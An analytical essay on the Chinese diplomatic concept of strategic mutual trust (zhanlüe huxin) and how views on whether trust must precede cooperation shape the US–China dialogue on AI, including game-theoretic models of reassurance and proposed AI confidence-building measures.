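# Strategic mutual trust (zhanlüe huxin) and the US–China dialogue on AI

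## What "strategic mutual trust" means in Chinese diplomacy

Strategic mutual trust (战略互信, *zhanlüe huxin*) is an established phrase in Chinese diplomacy for two states' confidence in each other's long-term intentions. Chinese leaders refer to trust when they explain what good relations with the United States require. Chinese scholars have also applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), including the risks of advanced systems and military uses.

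The two governments set up an official dialogue on AI in September 2026, and how far it can go depends partly on what the Chinese side means by trust. If trust has to come first, progress on AI must wait for progress on Taiwan and American technology controls, where the two governments are far apart. If trust grows out of cooperation, they can start with something small. They may also be able to work together usefully on AI with very little trust, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

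Track I talks are held between governments, while Track II talks are held between experts and former officials, who cannot commit their states. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that lowers the risk that states will misread each other. It requires much less of a government than strategic mutual trust does, since a state can set up a hotline with a government it considers hostile.

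### The words

战略 (*zhanlüe*) means "strategic" in the sense of long-term and overall. Chinese leaders use the word more broadly than the military sense that English readers may associate with phrases such as "strategic forces". In a speech in Seattle, President Xi Jinping paired 战略走向 ("strategic orientation") with 发展道路 ("development path") as things each country should understand about the other (Xi 2015, *习近平西雅图演讲(双语全文)*, bilingual text). Strategic mutual trust concerns where the other country is heading and what it will want in the future.

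互信 (*huxin*) combines "mutual" and "trust", and the character 信 can also mean keeping one's word. Both senses appear in the Chinese readout (the official summary) of Xi's meeting with President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. Han and Yang reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi cited the proverb 人无信不立, roughly "without 信, a person cannot stand". He then complained that American officials who say one thing and do another damage 互信.

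*通过新一代人、平台和项目建立中美互信(中英文对照)*, by a bilateral committee on building trust between the two countries (中美构建互信与增进关系双边委员会, 2022), split trust into the beliefs that the other side means well, that it can keep its promises, and that its behaviour is predictable. One of these beliefs can hold without the others. A hostile rival may be quite predictable, and a hotline helps with prediction without changing intentions. 战略互信 is mostly about intentions, which are the hardest of these to observe. Its opposite, 战略互疑 (*zhanlüe huyi*, strategic distrust), is the belief that the other side will pursue its main long-term goals at your side's expense. It is the subject of Wang and Lieberthal's joint study, *中美战略互疑* (2012).

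### Official uses since the 1990s

China emphasized trust in its diplomacy before it did so with Washington. In 1996 Chinese diplomats proposed a "new security concept" at the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security meeting of Asian and Pacific states. Takagi (2003), in *中国の「新安全保障観」*, traced the concept from there to a 1997 joint statement with Moscow, a March 1999 speech in Geneva in which President Jiang Zemin gave it a fixed form, and a July 2002 position paper for the ASEAN forum.

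That paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on the New Security Concept* (2002), put mutual trust ahead of the concept's other core elements, which were mutual benefit, equality and coordination. By the ministry's definition, states that trust each other look past ideological differences, discard the Cold War mentality, "refrain from mutual suspicion and hostility", and brief each other on their defence policies and major operations.

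Strategic mutual trust involves actions as well as beliefs. Briefing a neighbour on an operation is one such action. Discarding the "Cold War mentality" is another because, as Takagi pointed out, the term here means seeking security through military alliances. China's 1998 defence white paper stated more bluntly, in the chapter *The International Security Situation*, that security should rest on mutual trust and common interests and that neither arms nor alliances could guarantee it. Trust in this sense already required a major concession from the United States, whose position in Asia depends on its allies.

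The ministry was fairly flexible about whether trust or cooperation should come first. It wanted to strengthen trust through dialogue, and it recommended security cooperation between countries whose views differ. The forms of dialogue it accepted included non-governmental academic dialogue, which is effectively Track II. Its main example was an agreement on confidence-building measures in border areas that China had signed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan.

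Xi gave trust a more basic role when he visited Washington as vice president in February 2012. In his speech *Work Together for a Bright Future of China-US Cooperative Partnership*, Xi (2012) called strategic trust "the foundation for mutually beneficial cooperation" and added that more trust would bring broader cooperation. But the speech still puts some dealings before trust. Exchanges through existing channels help each side understand the other's intentions, this understanding builds trust, and trust then allows the two countries to realise the full potential of their cooperation.

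In 2013 Xi met President Barack Obama at Sunnylands, California, and pressed for a "new model of major-country relations" (新型大国关系), defined as no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and win-win cooperation (不冲突不对抗、相互尊重、合作共赢). In *Toward a New Model of Major-Country Relations* (Wang 2013), a speech at the Brookings Institution that September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said both presidents had agreed to build the new model and called it the summit's main outcome. A year later Xi told Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, that strategic trust was a "cornerstone" of the new model. *Building Strategic Trust in the U.S.-China Relationship* (Haenle 2014), an interview on the subject, starts from that remark.

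By Xi's Seattle speech of September 2015, the wording had changed. The first of his four requests was 正确判断彼此战略意图, "read each other's strategic intentions correctly". His explanation called for 多一些信任、少一些猜忌 (more trust, less suspicion), but the passage did not use the term 战略互信. Xi supported the point with two old stories, one about a tiger that people believe in because three men report it, the other about a man who suspects his neighbour of stealing his axe. He was treating distrust as an error of perception and, since he was speaking to Americans, evidently meant theirs. The theme recurs in Liu and Tan's readout of his meeting with Biden near San Francisco in November 2023, where the first of five "pillars" for the relationship is 正确认知, correct perception.

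### What Beijing attaches to trust

In the Washington speech, Xi asked for trust and then immediately for respect for China's "core interests", the matters on which Beijing says it will not compromise, above all Taiwan. He asked the United States to oppose Taiwan's independence "with concrete actions" and to handle Tibet prudently, and he quoted George Washington's remark that actions are a better test of friendship than words.

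The list has grown more explicit since. In Lima, Xi named four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. On the last, he said that no country should deprive another of its legitimate right to develop in order to preserve its own lead, and China objects to American controls on technology exports on the same grounds. More generally, Beijing wants an end to what it calls containment. Near San Francisco, Xi told Biden that China had no plan to surpass or replace the United States, and that the United States should have no plan to suppress and contain China.

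When Chinese officials say that two countries lack strategic mutual trust, they are in practice asking the other government to stop doing certain things. Governments cannot trust on demand or inspect each other's long-term intentions, so they judge by behaviour, and Chinese officials look hardest at behaviour on the matters they care about most. They therefore treat an arms sale to Taiwan as evidence of bad intentions as well as a grievance in itself.

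There is a good case that this is a sincere account of what makes relations safe. Haenle, who had handled China policy on the National Security Council staff under two presidents, described opposing interpretations of the same events in the Asia-Pacific. American officials saw China coercing its neighbours, while Chinese leaders saw the American "pivot" to Asia as an effort to isolate China and thought it had emboldened those neighbours. If Chinese leaders really believe this, cooperation with the United States looks dangerous to them until American conduct gives them reason to change their minds.

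Others read the language of trust as a bargaining condition. The requests come mostly from China. In the San Francisco readout Xi offers an assurance about China's plans, while Chinese officials' requests to Washington include specific acts, such as ending arms sales. Yamaguchi (2026), in *米中首脳会談と「建設的戦略安定関係」*, an analysis from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, argued that the new model failed because of core interests. These include China's political system, unification with Taiwan and territorial claims, probably maritime ones too, so an American promise to respect them would come close to accepting China's position on each. The Obama administration at first waited and then made clear that it would not accept the concept. Haenle objected on practical grounds, arguing that an effort to build trust will fail if it opens with one side demanding concessions from the other, and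 that trust comes from patterns of cooperation that work for both.

Official texts cannot show which reading is right, because a government would write the same sentences whether it was sincere or bargaining. Beijing's actions when its requests go unmet are better evidence. On 24 September 2026 Xi met President Donald Trump at the White House. The readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other (各展所长而不是相互设防) and could continue their AI dialogue. He asked separately for prudence on Taiwan, to lay a solid foundation for "strategic cooperation", and did not make the AI talks depend on it. That counts against the idea that trust over core interests is a strict precondition for talking about AI. The evidence is weaker, though, because Semafor reported that in May Trump was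 holding a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance", so Beijing may have felt that it was getting part of what it wanted.

### Constructive strategic stability

Since May 2026 the official name for the relationship has been built around stability. At their Beijing summit Xi and Trump adopted the formula "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (中美建设性战略稳定关系). The fullest official explanation is a press briefing by the foreign minister. Wang (2026), in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, described four kinds of stability:

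- positive stability, with cooperation as the mainstay (合作为主的积极稳定)
- healthy stability, with competition inside proper limits (竞争有度的良性稳定)
- constant stability, with manageable differences (分歧可控的常态稳定)
- lasting stability, in which both sides can expect peace (和平可期的持久稳定)

Wang included in the last of these a "bottom line" that both sides must keep to the three joint communiqués on which diplomatic relations rest, and must respect each other's systems, core interests and right to development. The briefing includes the conditions that used to accompany "trust" but does not use the word. Yamaguchi concluded that the formula reworks the new model, putting more weight on managing the relationship while keeping the same political precondition. Washington accepted the phrase this time, although the White House added its own qualifier about fairness and reciprocity.

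"Strategic stability" comes from nuclear policy, where it describes a balance in which neither side has reason to start a war. Shen Yi of Fudan University discussed that history in an interview translated by Tracking People's Daily in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*. Stability between the United States and the Soviet Union, he said, meant that they kept up basic mechanisms against nuclear war and runaway crises even in extreme confrontation, not that they had a high degree of mutual trust (互信). For China and the United States, he argued, strategic stability also involves political mutual trust (政治互信), limits on economic and technological rivalry, and respect for core interests. He said that an ever-broader American definition of national security in technology was one of the things that would undermine it.

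His Fudan colleague Wu Xinbo put more emphasis on institutions. In interviews translated in *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit* (Jia, 2026), Wu called Cold War stability "negative stability", which held because each side could destroy the other. He said the new kind needs working mechanisms for trade, diplomacy, security and exchanges between the two societies, because earlier hopeful labels had not always led to action. As a test, he said the United States should stop selling arms to Taiwan and state its opposition to Taiwanese independence. He acknowledged that this stability would give China time and space for development.

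Nye (2026), in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, offered a much less friendly interpretation. Nye set the formula at the end of a series of labels for the relationship:

| Period | Label | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 建设性战略伙伴关系 | constructive strategic partnership |
| early 2000s | 建设性合作关系 | constructive cooperative relationship |
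| 2009 | 积极合作全面关系 | positive, cooperative and comprehensive relationship |
| 2011 | 合作伙伴关系 | cooperative partnership |
| 2013 | 新型大国关系 | new type of major-country relations |
| 2026 | 建设性战略稳定关系 | constructive relationship of strategic stability |

On this reading, the formula is a downgrade. Nye observed that Beijing uses "constructive" and "stable" to describe strained relationships, as with Japan in October 2025, and drops the words when ties improve. He interprets strategic stability as a demand for non-interference, in which each side keeps to its own course and Beijing can present any later tariff, export control or arms sale to Taiwan as an American breach.

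The point about blame is persuasive, since Wang's bottom line contains the terms on which Beijing could make the accusation. It is less certain that the 2026 formula is a downgrade. Nye called it the first to drop partnership and cooperation as the lead idea, but the 2013 label contains neither word, and Wang put cooperation first among his four kinds of stability. Washington also never endorsed the more ambitious 2013 label, so Beijing has given up only an aspiration.

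CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, carried a third view. Sun Taiyi, a political scientist at Christopher Newport University in Virginia, called the formula an upgrade and said that it was "not necessarily based on deep mutual trust or ideological convergence". He argued that it rests on both sides recognising a shared interest in stability itself. Sun Taiyi does not speak for Beijing, but the state broadcaster was willing to publish the idea. Not every Chinese expert would go as far. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability*, wrote that the relationship will take shape only if the two sides build mutual trust, widen cooperation and produce concrete results. Sun Chenghao, the first of the two, is a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which is active in unofficial talks with Americans on AI.

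The evidence is too thin to conclude that Beijing has dropped 战略互信 in its dealings with Washington. Neither Wang's briefing in May nor Xinhua's *Chinese FM says China, U.S. should stay on course* (2026), an account of his call with Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 30 June, uses the language of trust. But these are a few texts from one summer, and Xi had already left the phrase out of the central passage of the Seattle speech. Trust also returned in a different form in September 2026, when Xi told Trump that the two countries could build peace 在累积互信中, "in the course of accumulating mutual trust". This wording omits "strategic", and trust is no longer the foundation that it was in 2012. It is listed after practical cooperation, healthy competition and the handling of differences, as something that the two countries build up over time.

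## Whether trust must come before cooperation

Chinese and American officials have tended to disagree about whether trust must come before cooperation. *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (Lieberthal and Wang, 2012) observed that Americans expect trust to come from working together on practical problems, while Chinese tend to want both sides to define the relationship first. Chinese diplomats therefore worked hard to get Washington to accept a label for the relationship. American officials at the time wanted more Chinese help with North Korea, Iran and climate change before they would call it a "constructive strategic partnership".

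### The 2012 study of strategic distrust

Kenneth Lieberthal directed the China center at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Wang Jisi was a leading specialist on the United States at Peking University. Each wrote the chapter on his own government's view, and neither edited the other's. They wrote the analysis and recommendations together. The English edition opens with the Chinese view and the Chinese edition with the American view, so readers in each country start with the other side's case. The two chapters are informed judgements about what leaders thought, and neither author held office at the time.

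A government can feel strategic distrust of another and still cooperate with it sincerely from day to day. "Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust" (2012) argued that distrust was growing even though the two governments already held more than sixty regular dialogues a year. It warned that the distrust could become self-fulfilling, because each side might provoke hostility by preparing for it.

Wang Jisi reported a widespread Chinese belief that the United States wanted to preserve its dominance and would try to hold China back. Chinese leaders saw American support for democracy and human rights as an attempt to undermine Communist Party rule. The United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan even though relations between Beijing and Taipei had improved since 2008. It was also using ships and aircraft to conduct surveillance close to China's coast, and the Obama administration had just announced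 its "pivot" to Asia. Chinese officials also resented American controls on technology exports.

Lieberthal wrote that strategic distrust was not yet the dominant view among top American officials. But they worried about Chinese weapons that seemed designed to attack American aircraft carriers and satellites, and about how little the Chinese military said about its plans. They also complained about cyber theft of trade secrets and China's limits on rare earth exports. American intelligence agencies reported that Chinese officials spoke in private as if one country's gain had to be the other's loss.

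"Addressing U.S.–China Strategic Distrust", a 2012 paper by Kenneth Lieberthal and Wang Jisi, traced the distrust to the difference between the two political systems, each side's poor understanding of how the other makes decisions, and the narrowing gap in power. Lieberthal and Wang did not expect the first to change much, but they had more hope of reducing the distrust caused by the other two. An example of the second came in January 2011, when China flew a new stealth fighter for the first time while the American defence secretary was in Beijing. Many Americans took this as a deliberate insult, but they could not tell whether China's civilian leaders had coordinated the flight with the military.

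Their recommendations included:

- more Chinese investment in the United States, an investment treaty, and a quick end to Washington's review of its export controls
- more openness from Beijing about how its political system works
- sustained talks about which military deployments would let China defend its core security interests and let the United States meet its obligations to allies
- shared vocabulary and principles for cyber operations
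- three-way dialogues with Japan and with India

Little of this came about. The two governments never concluded the investment treaty, and Washington later tightened its technology controls sharply. Lieberthal had described part of the difficulty in a Brookings interview, *U.S.-China Strategic Distrust a Major Problem* (2012). He said that distrust makes it hard to take the steps that could reduce it, and that policies that begin as hedges tend to become the main policy. The study also advised leaders to work out how to cooperate as much as possible despite deep distrust if dialogue failed.

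Yaping Wang (2012), in *Is U.S.-China Distrust Inevitable?*, questioned whether better understanding would help at all. Chinese leaders know why Washington sells arms to Taiwan and flies surveillance missions near the Chinese coast, and American leaders know why Beijing objects. The disputes continue because the two governments want different things, which further explanation will not change.

I think this objection is right about Taiwan and the flights. The study itself supports it, reporting that the two sides understood each other's positions on all major issues well. The objection is weaker on cases such as the stealth fighter, where Americans did not know who had decided what. Yaping Wang concluded that even if the military competition was zero-sum, the two countries could still find common ground elsewhere, particularly on security problems that do not set their armed forces against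 each other.

### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd gives a more exact account of how trust and cooperation depend on each other, defining trust as one state's estimate of the probability that another prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the first. He calls a state trustworthy if it wants to cooperate as long as the other does too, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit the other's cooperation.

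Suppose that two rivals must each decide whether to hold back a destabilising weapon. Holding back counts as cooperating, and deploying the weapon counts as defecting. For a trustworthy state the payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| It defects | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other state cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least 2/3. A state that puts the chance at 50% will defect, even though it would prefer mutual cooperation. If its rival reasons the same way, both get 2 instead of 4.

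One of two solutions is to make misplaced trust less harmful. If early warning gives a state time to respond when its rival defects, being exploited might be worth 1 instead of 0. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* + 1, and the threshold falls to 1/2, so the state needs less trust to cooperate, even though its trust in its rival has not grown.

The other way is to raise the estimate. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that states can do this with costly signals, which are acts that a trustworthy state is more willing to risk than an untrustworthy one, such as, perhaps, withdrawing troops from a border. Suppose that 90% of trustworthy rivals would withdraw, but only 30% of untrustworthy ones would. If 50 of 100 possible rivals are trustworthy, 45 trustworthy and 15 untrustworthy rivals would withdraw. A state that sees the withdrawal should therefore raise its estimate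 that the rival is trustworthy from 50% to 45/60, or 75%. If trustworthy rivals then cooperate and untrustworthy ones do not, that is enough to pass the original threshold of 2/3.

A signal that everyone would send, such as a friendly communiqué, leaves the estimate at 50%. If a rival declines to send the costly signal, the estimate falls to 12.5%. The costly signal and early warning can also work together. A state whose estimate starts at 25% raises it only to 50% after seeing the signal, which is too low for cooperation in the original game but just enough with early warning.

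So in this theory, trust does not have to come before cooperation. Kydd later went further and argued that trustworthy states can always reassure each other, however low their trust, if they begin with stakes of the right size. The first step has to be small enough for a nervous state to risk and large enough that a hostile one would rather cheat at once.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory at Purdue University. They paired 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, for repeated two-round games played for money. Each player received either trustworthy or untrustworthy incentives, and knew only the probability (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that the other was trustworthy. The first round's stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second.

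The signals worked as Kydd had predicted. When the first round was worth little, fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from trustworthy players, so cooperation was weak evidence of trustworthiness. At the highest stakes, the share rose to nearly 85%, but many trustworthy players were too afraid to cooperate. Pairs of trustworthy players did best with stakes in between. However, initial trust mattered much more than the theory allows. When the odds of facing a trustworthy player were 1/3, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with middling stakes.

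Yoder and Haynes deliberately made the test easy for the theory, with clear rules and no history between the players. Reassurance still worked less well than the theory predicted, which is a reason to expect less from it in real life. Students playing for a dollar a round are a poor guide to how governments behave, however. Small first steps can build trust, but they fail more often when trust is low.

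The model leaves out several things that matter between Beijing and Washington. In the model, the players agree on what counts as cooperation, but Americans mostly saw House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as consistent with existing policy, while Beijing saw it as a serious escalation. Each player is a single actor whose moves the other observes correctly, unlike the governments that Lieberthal and Wang described. The players' intentions stay fixed, although a rising state may want different things in twenty years. Two trustworthy players also have no real conflict of interest. If Yaping Wang is right about Taiwan, that dispute does not meet this condition, and no signal will change that.

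### The case for confidence-building, and the Chinese reply

In the terms of the example, most confidence-building measures are attempts to lower the threshold. In *U.S.-China: Addressing and Building Strategic Trust*, an essay for a Georgetown University student dialogue, Amy Duan (2017) urged the two countries to talk less about mutual trust and do more confidence-building. Duan, a master's student in translation at Beijing Foreign Studies University, began with the difference between the two words. Trust is a belief in the other side's good intentions, while confidence can be just a belief about what it can or will do. Chinese translations tend to blur this difference. The usual Chinese term for a confidence-building measure, 建立信任措施, literally means a measure for establishing trust.

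Duan argued that confidence-building measures (CBMs) are less demanding than mutual trust, since Washington and Moscow used them while far more hostile to each other than China and the United States are. Confidence can also mean believing another state's threats, which can keep the peace without any goodwill. A state can have confidence in itself too, and Duan thought a more self-assured China and a less anxious United States would both behave better. Talk of trust raises expectations that neither side will meet, and empty slogans make distrust worse.

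The Chinese reply is that technical measures cannot make up for hostile intentions and may even help a hostile state. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites foreign researchers who said that China's People's Liberation Army sees such measures as disadvantageous and as making brazen behaviour normal. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, made a similar point publicly in Singapore in June 2023, saying in effect that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' shores.

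If the danger of a collision discourages American patrols near China, a rule that makes encounters safer weakens that deterrent. In the example, suppose that a hotline makes open rivalry less dangerous and raises the payoff for mutual defection from 2 to 3. Defecting is then worth 3 whatever the other side does, and the threshold for cooperating rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Whether a measure helps therefore depends on whether it mainly protects states that cooperate or mainly makes confrontation less dangerous.

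The same argument also suits Beijing, because it shifts the discussion from how to fly safely to whether the Americans should be there at all. Washington considers the patrols lawful and would not agree to end them in exchange for a safety rule.

### What happened to the military agreements

The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It provided for regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, but set no detailed rules for encounters. In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. Diplomats settled the crisis with little help from the consultation agreement. Lieberthal recorded in the 2012 study that American officials also resented what they saw as China's refusal to discuss what had actually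 happened.

In November 2014 the two governments added two memoranda. One committed them to notify each other of major military activities. The other set rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and was extended to encounters in the air in 2015. Both memoranda were much more specific than the 1998 agreement, although neither was a binding treaty. Dangerous flying continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the decade before. The pilots had rules to follow, so they probably weren't acting out of ignorance. It is more likely that Beijing objected to the American flights and wanted to discourage them.

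Hotlines have a similar record. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. American officials regard hotlines as meant for times when the atmosphere is bad. Shoker and colleagues also cited another explanation, that officers in the Chinese system avoid reporting bad news or taking the blame for mistakes. If so, a better atmosphere would only partly solve the problem.

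Beijing has also withdrawn from talks about reducing danger to punish the United States over Taiwan, which it regards as a core interest. In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to the island, it cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. In July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation, which had been held only once, in November 2023.

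This record weakens Duan's argument. The two countries could sign confidence-building measures with little trust, as Duan expected, but the measures were least available in crises, when both sides most needed them. The Cold War comparison is also imperfect. Washington and Moscow kept their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea in force through periods of much worse relations, but their navies operated close to each other around the world and both wanted protection. China has mostly faced American patrols near its own coast, so it has had less to gain from making them safe.

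The record does not show that trust must come first, either. Xi and Biden agreed to restore the military talks in November 2023, about fifteen months after Beijing had cut them off, and the maritime meetings resumed the following April. Washington had not changed its position on arms sales to Taiwan. The talks required only that the two leaders find them useful again, which is much less than strategic mutual trust. There is also little evidence that the measures encouraged American risk-taking, as the Chinese reply implies. The United States was already flying close to China's coast long before 2014.

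### The measures proposed for AI in 2023

The 2023 paper by Shoker and colleagues came out of a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab organised to adapt confidence-building measures to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Participants came from AI companies, universities, government and research institutes. None of the named authors worked at a Chinese institution, so the paper's list of measures shows what people broadly on the American side thought worth offering.

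In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system wrongly identified the plane as military. The commander of a nearby ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian but said nothing, assuming the system was more reliable. If AI is involved in military decisions, a rival may find it even harder to tell whether an attack was ordered or resulted from human error or a malfunction.

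The last column below is an estimate of what each measure would require of two governments that distrust each other, based partly on the limits the participants pointed out.

| Measure | Purpose | What it demands in trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis hotline | To ask who or what caused an incident | Some: each side must answer, and believe part of what it hears |
| Incident sharing | To learn from accidents and near misses | A lot: each side must report its own failures honestly |
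| Model and system cards | To publish a system's uses, limits and test results | Little to publish, a lot to believe, since outsiders often cannot check them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | To show where AI-made images or text came from | Little: a state can start alone, although others may remove the marks |
| Collaborative red teaming | To search together for dangerous capabilities | A lot: testing a model reveals what it can do |
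| Table-top exercises | To rehearse a crisis | Some: players reveal how their side might react |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | To use common safety tests | Little for public material, a lot for anything close to weapons |

The hotline is the same kind of measure as the AI contact points that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has proposed and the AI incident channel of 2026. The participants knew about the balloon call, and concluded that a hotline may work only if both sides share some view of the risks. They hoped that joint exercises and incident reports would create that shared view, but admitted that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low. They had also not settled what would count as an incident for the reports.

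Participants were more hopeful about safety research, because a developer can share some of it without revealing how to make a model more capable. This is probably true of tests for whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but it is less true of red teaming, which is meant to discover capabilities. American export rules also already restricted what companies could share with foreigners about weapons. Access to data was one reward participants considered for states that accepted monitoring, but they doubted it would attract the United States or China, which both have plenty.

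One of the least demanding ideas was for governments to publish their procedures. A military could state the minimum tests that an AI system must pass, or just name the officials who must approve its use. A rival would learn very little about the technology and would still have to trust that the military follows its own rules.

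## How Fu Ying and other Chinese experts apply trust to AI

Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Australia, Britain and the Philippines. She founded CISS at Tsinghua University in 2018 and was its first chair.

Fu argues that the risks of AI cross borders and that only joint action can contain them. In later texts, she adds that American technology restrictions destroy the basis for joint action, so Washington has to change its conduct. Other Chinese experts point to the same risks but ask for much less before joint work can begin.

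### Fu Ying's argument

In November 2019 Fu appeared on a panel about AI in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In her published remarks, Fu said that before discussing how to handle the technology, China and the United States had to work out whether they were going to cooperate or confront each other. Washington and Moscow had accepted restraints only after crises that threatened to destroy humanity, and she asked whether the world needed a bigger crisis this time.

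This is the order that Lieberthal and Wang had described as typically Chinese. A year later Fu was more practical. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), she and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, published paired essays on military AI after three rounds of unofficial talks. Fu thought a total ban on AI weapons was unachievable, so she wanted countries to apply existing international law to them and to agree on targets and data that should be off limits. The Chinese team had proposed five grades of weapon autonomy, which would make it easier to specify where a human must decide.

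Fu wrote that no one or two countries could solve these problems alone, and that China and the United States should start official discussions on norms. She set no conditions about American conduct. Allen urged speed for a different reason, arguing that armed forces will be less willing to give up any AI once they have built it into their plans.

Fu prominently criticized American policy at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. In CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), she recalls telling Kissinger that people could probably control the machines if China and the United States worked together with other countries, but that the machines were more likely to win if countries used advanced AI against each other. She then says that American efforts to block China's technology have poisoned (毒化) the atmosphere for cooperation.

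Fu also sorted the dangers of AI into three levels: risks from using the technology, risks from its future development, and geopolitical interference. Under this scheme, American export controls are themselves a safety problem. Supporters of the controls would disagree, since they think slowing China's military use of AI improves safety.

In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an article for the journal *Horizons* that mentions events of September 2025, Fu wrote that Washington restricts China's technological development and shows little willingness to discuss AI governance with Beijing. She argued that major powers must not put narrow self-interest above the interests of humankind, and cited "certain current U.S. policies" as an example of doing so.

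The first half of the argument is strong for some risks and weaker for others. A pathogen designed with the help of AI won't stop at a border, and one careless country could undo the precautions of the rest. But the US and China can each regulate and test their own companies' models without the other's help.

The claim about restrictions is stronger than the evidence supports. Restrictions can damage a relationship without making cooperation impossible, and Fu's own article contains a counterexample, since she praises the CISS–Brookings talks for continuing despite declining trust. She also lists bilateral dialogue with the United States among China's achievements, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States barely engages.

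Fu's requests have also become more one-sided. In a November 2020 *New York Times* article, she said Beijing should listen to American companies' reasonable concerns about intellectual property, cybersecurity and privacy. The Paris remarks and the *Horizons* article contain no comparable request of China.

### What Fu says about trust

Fu does not use 战略互信 or "strategic trust" in the essay with Allen, the Paris remarks or the *Horizons* article. Her wording varies:

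| Date | Text | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | Beijing panel | First decide whether to cooperate or confront each other |
| November 2020 | *New York Times* article | 准确判断对方的意图 (judge the other side's intentions accurately) |
| December 2020 | Essay with Allen | No mention of trust |
| February 2025 | Paris remarks | 尊重彼此核心利益 (respect each other's core interests), with no mention of trust |
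| After September 2025 | *Horizons* article | "declining mutual trust" |

Some versions of the Paris remarks omit the request to respect core interests. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, an opinion article based on the same event, leaves it out and cites Xi telling Trump that the two countries have extensive common interests. Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025) does the same. The CISS text includes the request, but Fu presents it as China's general position rather than a condition for AI talks.

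Fu does not object to the word "trust" itself. APARC's *Rebuilding Trust* (2016), a notice from Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research center, announced a talk by her under that title. In her texts on AI, however, the condition she sets concerns how Washington treats Chinese technology companies, regardless of what either side believes about the other. This puts her closest to those who think trust must come first, except that her precondition is American conduct rather than trust.

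In practice Fu has been more flexible. She helped start the talks with Brookings while relations were worsening, and in February 2026 she called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

### Other Chinese positions in 2026

Sun Chenghao of CISS sees a lack of trust as an obstacle on nuclear matters but thinks cooperation in other areas is likely to build trust. His colleague Xiao Qian thinks that useful cooperation can begin with very little trust, and Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a crisis channel that would need hardly any. All three contribute to CISS's AI project, so they are unlikely to represent Chinese experts who see no point in talking to Americans.

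Xiao (2026) wrote in March, in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, that China's diplomatic and security culture traditionally tends to see trust as a precondition for cooperation. From this perspective, when distrust is deep, formal cooperation on sensitive technology can look riskier than no cooperation. Xiao argued for an exception for AI because it is unpredictable and spreads quickly, and a system out of control could harm countries on both sides of a rivalry.

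Xiao called it unrealistic to expect "strategic mutual trust" on AI. She proposed limited technical cooperation, including information about accidents, basic safety principles for high-risk uses, and crisis communication. Its purpose was "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation."

Before the September summit, Xiao (2026) was more specific in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggesting that the two governments start with misuse by criminals and terrorists. She wrote that they could name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also designate emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which might later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. One practical difficulty, Xiao noted, is that in both countries companies and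 universities have much of the expertise on advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis.

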